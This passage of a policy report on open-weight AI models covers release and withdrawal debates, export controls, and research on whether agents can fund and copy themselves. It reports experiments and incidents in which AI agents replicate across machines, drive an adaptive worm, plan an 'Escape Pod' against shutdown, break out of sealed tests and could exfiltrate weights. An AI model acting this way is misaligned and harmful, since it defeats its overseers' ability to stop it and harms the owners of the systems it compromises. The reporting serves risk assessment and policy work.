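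Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. In effect, the tests would replace a guess about $q$ with a measurement while the developer can still decide not to publish. He concedes that they would have to be global, which would require China's cooperation. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that Amodei had argued in June that governments should be able to block a frontier model found to pose unacceptable risks.

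He also disputes the claim that open access helps defenders more than attackers. In his example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years. Anthropic sells closed models, so it could benefit if the tests made open releases slower or more expensive.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees a greater risk in government restrictions, which it fears would harm innovation and liberty. It cites the Hugging Face break-in as a case where an open model helped the defenders. It wrongly names Claude as the attacker instead of OpenAI's agents, but Hugging Face's staff did use an open model to analyse the attack.

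Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, considers it inevitable that some agents will pay for their own computing and have no human owner. He therefore argues that banning open models would not solve the problem, and that people might even want more open models for self-defence. If he is right, the loss occurs whether or not a particular developer publishes, so only the benefits of release should count in that developer's decision. But Ball is also very unsure how many such agents there will be, and his estimates range from relatively few to a vast population. If a release increased their number or made them more capable, the added loss would count against it.

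Others want a limit on how capable an openly released model can be. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory safety reviews would mean little unless the government also banned models that failed them, including open ones. It compares the objection that criminals would download banned models anyway to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The comparison is imperfect because a gun is much harder to copy than a file, but a ban could still stop a developer from publishing a model.

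Özcan and colleagues propose a more gradual system in which a developer could release a model more openly as it showed that the model was safe. Any such system needs a test for the specific danger. A limit based on measured ability would also miss skills that someone later adds through training, as the Llama example suggests.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, agrees that open models have no kill switch but thinks a US ban would leave open-model development to China. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars, paid only on delivery, to developers whose open models meet set standards for safety and performance. Leading companies could also sell smaller American developers the right to train on their models' outputs.

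According to Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, a congressional report in November 2026 also recommended building up American open models. It found that open models received 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter in August, and that most of these models were Chinese. Safer American models might attract many ordinary businesses, but they would have less effect on abusers, who could keep using whichever model refused the fewest requests.

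### The risk of depending on a model that someone can withdraw

A provider's power to withdraw a model can also harm people who use the model properly. The suspension of Fable 5 showed this risk. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The July letter's signatories also call a small number of closed models "single points of failure".

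Chinese developers took advantage of the US order. The day after it was issued, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised that businesses anywhere could download it and run it on their own hardware, Lawfare reported.

The two-period model can include the risk of a wrongful shutdown. Suppose a harmless hosted model has a 25 percent chance of being unavailable in the second period because of a mistaken or political order. Its expected benefit over two periods falls from 12 to 10.5, and the left side of the inequality rises from 7.6 to about 9. Immediate release is then better than permanent hosting for losses up to about 180 per period, instead of 152. This strengthens the case for open weights, but not enough to justify immediate release in this example, where the possible loss is 200.

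Downloading the weights protects a user from losing that model but doesn't guarantee access to the next one. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that European countries that rely uncritically on Chinese open models only exchange one dependency for another. Some users also face legal risks. National Law Review cautions that US companies with export law obligations could violate them by how they use a Chinese model.

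### Harm that continues and harm that happens once

Most of these arguments concern hacking or biological weapons, with agents that keep running a secondary issue at best.

| Position | Main harms discussed | Persistent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and the other signatories | Hacking, dependence on a few providers | Not addressed |
| Amodei, for Anthropic | Hacking, biological attacks, misalignment | Relevant to tests for misalignment |
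| Ball, in Hyperdimensional | Agents with no owner | The main subject |
| Cato Institute | Hacking, overregulation | Not addressed |
| Hedlin | Hacking, biological weapons | Not addressed |

The distinction matters because withdrawing a model reduces some harms more than others. A fraudulent email agent causes new harm every day it runs. If it depends on a hosted model, withdrawing that model prevents further fraud, though it cannot undo past fraud. The two-period model fits this case well because the loss continues for as long as the AI model is available.

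Someone planning a biological attack may need a model's help only briefly. Once they have usable instructions for making a weapon, withdrawing the model does little to stop them. In the two-period model, nearly all the loss from that attacker would come in the first period, whether the provider hosted the AI model or released its weights. Hosting could still be much safer, because classifiers might block the requests and staff might notice the account, but these benefits come from monitoring rather than from the ability to withdraw the model. Withdrawal would still help against other people who had not yet asked for instructions.

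Cutting off a hacker's access to a model may prevent only some of the harm. The hacker may keep a stolen password, but needs continued access to the model to find new flaws. Delaying access can also reduce the damage permanently if software companies use the time to fix their products.

Irreversibility should therefore count most for harms that start late and continue, such as those caused by an agent that nobody notices for months. The public debate offers the least evidence about $q$ and $L$ for these harms. Passing a test for biological knowledge would not show whether a model would make a dangerous persistent agent. To find that out, a developer would need to test whether the model can obtain money and computing power, copy itself and recover from interruptions, including after someone has removed its safety training.

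### What US export controls can reach

The US government has so far applied export controls to closed models but not to open weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The requirement did not cover open models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, says the department considered their benefits greater than their risks at the time. In May 2025 the department began withdrawing the whole framework and told officials not to enforce it.

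In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, indicated that the administration opposed export controls on open models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). The options reported in July 2026 suggest that at least some officials had become more willing to restrict Chinese open models.

For the Fable directive, Commerce relied instead on a law about emerging technologies and on a regulation that lets it require licences when an item might reach foreign military intelligence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that treating access to a model as an export is novel. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it unsettled whether such access is an export, since a foreign user who sends a prompt receives an answer but not the weights.

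Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. Before publication there are several places where a government could apply such controls:

- *Chips.* A developer needs many advanced processors to train a leading model. Amodei supports limits on selling them to China and says this would also hamper the training of dangerous models beyond the reach of US law.
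- *Private weights.* A government can require a licence before a company sends unpublished weights abroad.
- *Hosted access.* A provider can refuse foreign customers, though Anthropic could not identify them quickly enough in June. Limits on access could also make it harder to train an open model on a closed model's outputs.

These controls lose most of their effect once a model's weights are published, because US export rules generally do not apply to software and technology that anyone can already obtain freely. Just Security, another publication on national security law, predicts that attempts to keep open models from particular countries will be porous. It recommends assessing the risk of each model and choosing a suitable form of release instead.

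Requiring a licence to publish weights would allow a check before release, but the requirement might violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites court decisions that treat computer code as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. The AI Kill Switch Act would not create such a requirement.

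### European and Chinese rules

The European Union regulates companies that supply models and does not require a licence to publish weights. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

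The Act exempts open-source models from the documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the Chinese models trained with the most compute used about twice that amount. Developers of models above the threshold have to assess and reduce serious risks even if they publish the weights. The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the provider could not recall copies that other people had already downloaded.

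China, the source of most leading open models, proposed controls on exporting AI technology on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights and other core technology if the model met any one of these conditions:

- It took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in a recognised evaluation, which could measure performance, safety or even how much people use it.

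According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The draft would not apply to technology that is already public. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government plans streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. The draft also appears intended to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property, according to ChinaTalk.

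The draft would ban some exports completely. *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, by Colville, lists among them AI with strong abilities to attack computers, escape from test environments and replicate itself. This ban could apply directly to persistent agents, but it may be meant for malicious code that replicates, not for models that copy their own weights.

China and the United States have taken nearly opposite approaches. In June the US government restricted foreigners' access to a hosted model. The Chinese draft would let foreigners use hosted models but require licences for the weights. The Chinese approach fits the irreversibility argument better, because the government would decide before strangers had copies.

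A government that announces restrictions on an irreversible act before they take effect may also cause more people to do it sooner. ChinaTalk points out that developers have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final, since models that are already public would be exempt.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) reports that the rules were still a draft on 17 November. A temporary duty to register certain exports, including licensing weights for use abroad, had already taken effect. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may include open releases.

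### Could frontier open releases end?

Colville expects Beijing to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, partly because they are central to its AI strategy. China has used automatic licences for goods imports since 2004, and these usually take ten working days. But the proposed system for technology exports would also let officials delay or block a particular model. Thorbecke similarly concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting models out for now but making clear that it could stop them.

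*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the US think tank Center for a New American Security, examines what this might mean for other countries. It interprets the draft as a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's policy towards open models. Many governments have reason to care about such a shift. An index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China includes 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they were built. Of these, 19 started from an existing open model and another four did so in part, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*.

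If China stopped licensing its best models for release, these governments could keep the weights they had but might have to find another source for the next generation. Someone running a harmful agent on Kimi K3 could also keep running it, though the new restrictions could prevent the agent from getting a better Chinese open model.

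## What is the evidence that agents can keep running without a provider?

An agent with no model provider can run for as long as somebody pays for its hardware. Nobody has publicly demonstrated an agent that runs for long without a person's money or help. Researchers have tested the two abilities such an agent would need, earning money and copying itself to new machines. So far, agents have done much better at copying.

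### What a self-sustaining agent would need

In the paper on self-funding agents mentioned earlier, Qu and colleagues define a *self-sovereign agent* by four properties:

- *Operational independence.* The agent works without a person watching each step.
- *Resource autonomy.* It obtains and spends enough money or paid services to keep running without a human sponsor.
- *Persistence.* It can move or copy itself to other machines, so no single party can easily shut it down.
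- *Adaptive capability.* It changes its tools or strategy when conditions change, for example when a website closes its account.

They arrange agents in four levels, each of which adds one of these properties.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works for long periods using a sponsor's accounts and money | Ending its process or revoking its credentials |
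| 2 | Also covers its own costs | Shutting down the machine or account it depends on |
| 3 | Also starts copies on new machines | Removing copies faster than they appear, or a change it cannot adapt to |
| 4 | Also revises its own strategy and code | No single party |

The email agent described earlier is at Level 1 even if its owner self-hosts the model, because the owner still pays for everything. To reach Level 2, an agent's expected revenue must at least cover its costs:

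$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C$$

In this formula, $R$ is revenue over a chosen period and $C$ is everything the agent spends in that time, including on failed attempts. Level 3 has a second condition, that new copies start faster than other people remove old ones:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Suppose each copy starts a new one every five days and survives for ten days, on average. The replication rate is then 0.2 per day and the removal rate is 0.1 per day, so the population doubles about once a week. But if there is only one copy at the start, there is a 50 percent chance that it and all its descendants will die out, because someone might remove it before it starts another. With ten copies at the start, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent.

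This calculation assumes that each copy survives or fails independently of the others. That would not be true if all the copies paid their bills from one wallet, because whoever controlled it could cut them all off. Qu and colleagues expect developers to start with a shared wallet, or with separate wallets that pass surplus money back, because they can profit from either. Copies with fully independent wallets would be harder to stop but would earn the developer nothing.

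Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, but they acknowledged in April 2026 that no full example existed. In their levels, an agent learns to earn money before it learns to copy itself. An agent could skip earning money by running on hacked machines, whose owners would pay for the hardware and electricity.

### Can a small model pay its way?

Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, fits on a single A100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Renting an A100 cost $1 to $2 an hour in May 2026, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The table compares a rented A100 with the 24-gigabyte graphics card from the earlier hardware example, at the same prices as before. It also adds an invented $4 a day for tools and transaction fees.

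| Hardware | Cost per day | Cost per week, with tools and fees |
|---|---|---|
| 24-gigabyte card that someone already owns | $1.26 for electricity | $37 |
| Rented 24-gigabyte card | $12 | $112 |
| Rented A100 | $24 to $48 | $196 to $364 |

The same machine runs the model and the harness, so one bill covers both inference and cloud costs. Failed attempts don't add to the rent, but they use up time the agent could have spent earning money.

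Agents have sometimes earned enough to cover these small sums. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would cover a week's rent for the 24-gigabyte card and leave $88. At that rate, the agent could afford a second machine for a week after about nine days. But this was one week's income, reported by the person who built the agent. A second copy writing similar posts might also mostly take readers from the first.

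Freelance work is a harder test. If an attempt at a job takes $t$ hours on a machine that costs $c$ per hour, and a successful job pays $w$, the agent breaks even when its success rate is

$$p = \frac{ct}{w}$$

Suppose an agent takes on jobs that each pay $200 and require ten hours on a machine that costs $1.50 an hour. It needs to succeed at 7.5 percent of them to cover the $15 it spends on each. Qu and colleagues report that leading agents completed only about 2.5 percent of projects to a professional standard on the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark built from real freelance projects in fields such as 3D animation, game development and architecture. At that rate, the agent would earn an average of $5 for every $15 it spent.

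The 2.5 percent figure is a poor guide to current agents, since models have improved a lot since 2025. In this example, an agent that succeeded three times as often would cover its rent. But an agent that failed at more than nine jobs in ten would probably get bad reviews and lose its account, so it would need a much higher success rate to keep finding work. Qu and colleagues know of no comprehensive benchmark that measures an agent's revenue and costs together.

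Some of the largest sums have come from cryptocurrency. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and wallet, became a "crypto millionaire", as the BBC put it in a 2025 headline. A million dollars would rent the 24-gigabyte card for more than 200 years, so one windfall could keep a small agent running even if it never earned anything again. Qu and colleagues still count Truth Terminal as only partly self-sovereign. They note that most agents of this kind rely on a single source of income, typically a "meme coin" whose value depends on attention, and that a change in a platform's rules could end that income.

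Crime could be another source of income. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may find that fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this.

### Six agents on an allowance

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could support themselves on the open internet. They built six agents on OpenClaw and gave them no task except, in effect, to keep running. The paper covers about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, and the experiment was still going on.

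| Agents | Model | Could a provider cut them off? |
|---|---|---|
| sami, uro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |
| liv, ne | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes |
| me | GPT-5.4 | Yes |
| nyx | Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, run locally | No |

The researchers gave the agents a starting balance of $600 and planned to let them run until it was gone. Each call to a model reduced the balance, and an agent with nothing left would count as dead. No agent earned enough to keep running before the money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept the agents running with a "basic income" of $15 a day.

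The agents' first income came from a short book that sami compiled from its essays and put on sale. Six days later a stranger bought a copy for $5, a third of one day's allowance.

Some of the early spending was wasted. The harness woke sami every five minutes, at a few cents each time, and overnight wake-ups on which it did nothing used up most of its daily budget. The researchers then lengthened the interval. Masumori and colleagues also blame online sign-up forms, phone checks and tests for telling humans from software, which blocked the agents from many ways of earning money.

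People helped throughout by creating accounts, repairing failures and adding features that the agents asked for. The researchers also changed the agents' instructions, removing OpenClaw's default instruction against pursuing self-preservation, replication or resources and describing the agents as artificial life. The agents then became much more active without prompting, but the researchers made other changes at the same time and cannot say how much each contributed.

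The agents prepared for losing their machines by designing an "Escape Pod" protocol. Under it, the group would first agree that an agent's machine had died, and an encrypted copy could then move elsewhere. They also learned to be wary of strangers after liv used an API key from an unsolicited email and only later checked who had sent it. Masumori and colleagues saw no agent try to seize resources or escape containment, but they note that people were monitoring the agents and could stop any of them.

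OpenLife is fairly weak evidence that agents cannot support themselves. Masumori and colleagues found that the models were much better at solving a problem someone gave them than at finding problems worth solving, so an agent with a specific business to run might have earned more. It also provides little evidence about small local models, since only one of the six agents used one and the book came from an agent that ran on Claude.

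### The Palisade study

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a security lab, tested whether agents could copy themselves to another computer. In each run, an agent had to break into a target machine that had one planted weakness, then install a model and a harness there. The run counted as a success if the installed model answered requests.

| Model that did the work | Model it installed | Successes, leaving out refusals | Rate | Rate with refusals included |
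|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

The published rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. This makes sense for judging what a criminal could do, because someone who has open weights can train the refusals away, but it is less suitable for predicting what an unmodified model would do. The samples are also small. With 16 successes in 48 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 22 to 47 percent.

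Air and colleagues had Claude install Qwen because Claude had no access to its own weights, so its 81 percent does not mean that it copied itself. Anthropic could have stopped Claude by banning the account, but that would not have stopped the copies of Qwen that Claude had already installed. Someone could therefore use a strong hosted model to set up weaker agents that no provider controls.

The copies could sometimes make further copies. In one demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single instruction. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, it had copied itself to a machine in the United States, and its successors had copied themselves to machines in Finland and India. No one intervened until the researchers ended the test.

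In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19 percent for the first copy, 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. The copies had to break into different targets at each stage, so the fall does not necessarily mean they had become less capable.

Newer models did far better than older ones. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and GPT-5 in none of 47. Qwen3.6-27B, which Air and colleagues ran on a single A100, outperformed both much more expensive closed models from the previous year.

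### The worm study

A computer worm is malware that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Most worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so companies can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks use. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that used an open-weight model to work out a different approach for each machine.

Researchers tested the worm on an isolated network that imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines including servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each machine had at least one planted weakness. In 15 runs, the worm started on one attacking machine and ran for seven days without human help. Because the worm could rewrite its own code, the researchers checked each machine independently rather than relying on the worm's logs alone.

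| Result | Average per run |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines fully taken over | 23.1 |
| Machines running a new copy of the worm | 20.4 |
| Generations of copies | 5.1, with a maximum of 7 |

The copies therefore reached about 62 percent of the network. The paper also says the worm took over 73.8 percent, but 23.1 machines out of 33 is 70 percent. The 73.8 percent figure matches the number of takeovers divided by the number of weaknesses found.

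Only 44 percent of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded. The rest failed mainly because the model made mistakes in its code. The worm still spread because many copies kept trying.

The abstract describes a worm that runs its model on compromised machines, but in the 15 main runs the model ran on a shared group of the researchers' own processors. Guan and colleagues shared the processors because they had too few to run several networks in parallel otherwise. They separately tested setting up the model and a working copy of the worm on a compromised machine with a suitable processor, and 68.8 percent of the 32 attempts succeeded. They acknowledge that the main runs may make the worm look faster than it would be if it had to rely on the first few processors it captured.

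The main runs are good evidence that a small open model can direct a spreading worm, but they do not show a worm supplying its own computing power for a week. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with a processor that could run the model. In the intended design, copies of the worm on the other machines would send their requests to one of those five, much as an agent sends requests to an inference host.

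Guan and colleagues also tried the worm on three machines with flaws that became public after the model's training had ended. Given public information about the flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An old model may therefore stay more useful for hacking than its training date suggests, provided it can read about new flaws.

### Models on cheap television boxes

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether AI models could spread among household devices, which often have poor security. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* describes one test in which researchers ran a small Google model across 15 off-brand Android television boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a repost of an article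 that is hostile to Anthropic. At that speed, a 500-token output would take more than 20 minutes. Such an agent could still send spam or look for new machines, but only very slowly.

Another test measured whether models could complete the whole process of spreading across a simplified network. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the separate steps but struggled to do them all in sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open model tested that completed the process. It spread to all eight test machines in four of its five trials.

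GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, however. It ran on its own server and put a much smaller Llama model on the test machines, according to Freedom Bunker. A television box cannot hold a model as large as GLM-5.2. Switching off the server would have removed the only model in the test that could carry out the whole process. Anthropic had also left the machines easy to break into, and it called the results an upper bound on real-world success.

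Anthropic estimates that models small enough for such devices could spread on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The estimate is an extrapolation, and Anthropic competes with open models. Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate autonomous replication through commercial data centres, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026).

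Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) also quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who considers the scenario reasonable to think about after the summer's incidents but warns against treating it as a prediction because nobody yet knows how likely it is. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried because a system that improvises and has no central service might be hard to contain.

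### From a test network to the internet

All these copying experiments made the task easier than it would be outside a laboratory. The researchers planted the weaknesses or removed security steps, and neither Air's targets nor Guan's network had active defenders. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Palisade itself expects strong defences to stop most attempts immediately. Air and colleagues also told their agents which machine to attack, and they think the main obstacle in practice would be finding one that is reachable, vulnerable and has a suitable processor.

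Qu and colleagues' second condition gives a rough idea of how much harder the real world would have to be to stop the population of copies from growing. Air and colleagues found that making a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a 2024 report in which companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. If a copy makes one attempt an hour and survives for ten days, it makes 240 attempts. The population grows if more than one succeeds on average, which requires a success rate above about 0.4 percent.

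| Assumed conditions | Success rate per attempt | Average successors in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| As in Palisade's test of Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 80 |
| One machine in 100 is suitable and vulnerable | 0.33% | 0.8 |
| One machine in 1,000 is suitable and vulnerable | 0.033% | 0.08 |

The population would slowly die out if one machine in 100 were suitable, but grow if one in 50 were. No experiment has measured this share, so we cannot tell from the laboratory results whether the population would grow or die out on the internet. The ten-day figure is also uncertain. An owner might quickly notice a stranger using an expensive processor, but an agent might also give up on an unsuitable machine in minutes and try many more than 240.

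Palisade's public simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets and uses the success rates and copying times from the study. In the simulation, copies made by Claude Opus reached 13,000 in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade describes this as an upper limit.

The researchers also told their agents to spread. Air and colleagues distinguish a model's capability to copy itself from its propensity to try, and their study measured only capability. According to their summary of earlier research, the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even though models' scores on replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. In another study, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computing cluster and came under operational pressure.

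UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute tests steps separately in a sandbox, with simulated cloud and payment services where possible. A model that passes most of the steps may still fail to complete all of them in sequence, as small models did in Anthropic's tests.

An agent's tendency to spread matters most when the agent is misaligned and acts on its own initiative. A criminal can tell an agent to spread, and the copies then pass the instruction on, as they did between Canada and India.

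### The record outside the laboratory

News coverage through October 2026 includes no confirmed case of an agent population sustaining itself in the wild. Bonifacic (2026) still treated self-replicating AI as a future development in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, published on 31 October.

None of the confirmed incidents of 2026 showed an agent that could keep running without a provider. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's network in July but did not try to copy their own weights. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026). One of the models uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before it was removed. The malware spread beyond the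 test, but Claude was a hosted model that Anthropic could stop.

Ordinary malware already survives on machines its operators don't own or rent. In 2025, Cybernews reported on Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices. That is enough for 120,000 groups of 15 boxes like Anthropic's, although boxes in different homes would exchange data more slowly than boxes in one laboratory. Kimwolf shows that insecure devices are plentiful, which removes one possible obstacle for an AI worm, but it doesn't show that a model could spread among them by itself.

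The lack of confirmed cases is better evidence against some kinds of agent than others. A population that doubled every few days by breaking into computers would probably attract attention, because victims would notice missing computing power and security companies would collect samples. A few agents that paid for cloud servers with honest work or a cryptocurrency windfall might go unnoticed, because the cloud companies would see only customers who paid on time. Even an investigator who found one might struggle to tell whether a person was still directing it.

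## Are open or stolen weights the likelier start of an ownerless agent population?

An ownerless agent population is more likely to start from open weights, mainly because far more people could try to start one that way. The weights of a leading closed model are hard to steal, and a thief would have good reasons to keep them under control. But a population that started from stolen weights could be more dangerous, and if a model copied out its own weights, no person would have to steal them.

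### What open release changes

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) splits autonomous replication into exfiltration, in which a model steals its own weights by copying them to an outside server, and adaptation, in which it learns to work in its new environment. A closed model needs both abilities to get away from its developer, but an open model needs only adaptation because its weights are already on other people's machines.

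The table lists the ways in which a population could start without a provider.

| Origin | Security failure needed | Who starts the population |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | None | Anyone who holds the weights and has enough hardware |
| Theft | An outsider or a dishonest employee gets past the developer's defences | The thief, or someone who gets a copy from the thief |
| Leak | Someone with authorised access passes the weights on | Anyone who finds a copy |
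| Self-exfiltration | The model gets past the developer's defences | The model |

A developer that discovers a theft of its weights can fix the flaw that allowed it, which may prevent another. An open release involves no such flaw, and the weights remain usable indefinitely. Someone who downloaded Kimi K3 in 2026 could use it to start an agent population in 2030, with a much better harness than anyone has today.

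Someone who launches agents on open or stolen weights usually owns those agents at first. The agents become ownerless only if that person abandons them or loses control of them. But if a model exfiltrates itself, the copy may have no owner from the moment it starts running.

### How well do AI companies protect their weights?

RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about how to protect model weights. Its report (RAND 2024) describes 38 ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The possible attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. The report also defines five security levels.

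The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block. If a company's secure network allowed only 10 gigabytes a day to leave, a thief would need 140 days to get out a 1.4-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3 at 4 bits. Compression would shorten this. A thief may be able to compress the weights more than an ordinary user would, because the user needs them to run quickly, while the thief can decompress them slowly after the theft.

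A successful thief would have little trouble using the weights. According to RAND, the thief would also need computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because more employees need to know it and it contains much less information. The thief might even be able to work it out from the weights.

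Later assessments suggest that companies can stop ordinary attackers but perhaps not the most capable ones. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) judged that defending against the most capable cyberattacks would take years of work and require far more than leading companies were doing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the 2024 framework from weights to technical know-how, finds that most leading developers may already have measures similar to those at its lower security levels. This leaves open how many companies could keep out a determined state.

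The Hugging Face incident tested a company's defences against an attacker that was already inside. OpenAI reported that its agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to their test environment, then gained more privileges and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the agents also penetrated OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets. A model exfiltrating itself would need to take many of the same steps. But the incident does not mean these agents could have taken the model weights, because a company can guard weights separately from such secrets.

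In 2024 RAND counted only one publicly known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited the leak of Meta's LLaMA and a leak that the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed in January 2024. Meta had already given LLaMA's weights to outside researchers, so no one had to break into the company to leak them.

No confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights has become public since then. This is only modest evidence that none has happened, because a developer may not notice that its files were copied, and a state that had stolen a model would have no reason to announce it.

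### What stolen weights would offer

*Greater capability* is the clearest advantage of stolen weights. The best closed models are several months ahead of open ones on most tests, and the gap was large in the long simulated attacks that AISI and CAISI ran. A stolen model might be much better at finding new machines, earning money and recovering from failures. The advantage would last only until open models caught up, so a thief who waited a year to use the stolen model might gain little over someone who downloaded an open one.

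*Fewer built-in limits* would be a smaller advantage of stolen weights. A thief would avoid the classifiers that a company runs alongside its hosted model, and might get an internal version with little safety training. But open weights offer nearly the same freedom. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them.

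The higher cost of running a leading closed model counts against stolen weights. Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, supposes that Claude Mythos needs 20 or 30 of Nvidia's B300 processors. If each rented for $6 an hour, an invented price, 30 of them would cost about $130,000 a month, compared with $360 for the 24-gigabyte graphics card from the earlier examples. A population based on the stolen model could share the bill among many agents, but would need to earn about 360 times as much just to keep its first copy of the weights running.

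Goedecke concludes that such a model is too large to survive in the wild. If it hacked one of the few data centres able to run it, he argues, the owner would notice that someone was using millions of dollars' worth of hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster that no authority monitors.

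The two claims are compatible, because Goedecke is describing a model that has to take its hardware from someone else. A state or a rich criminal group could buy or rent 30 processors without attracting much attention. Size is a bigger obstacle for a model that escapes on its own than for one run by a well-funded thief.

### Would a model copy out its own weights?

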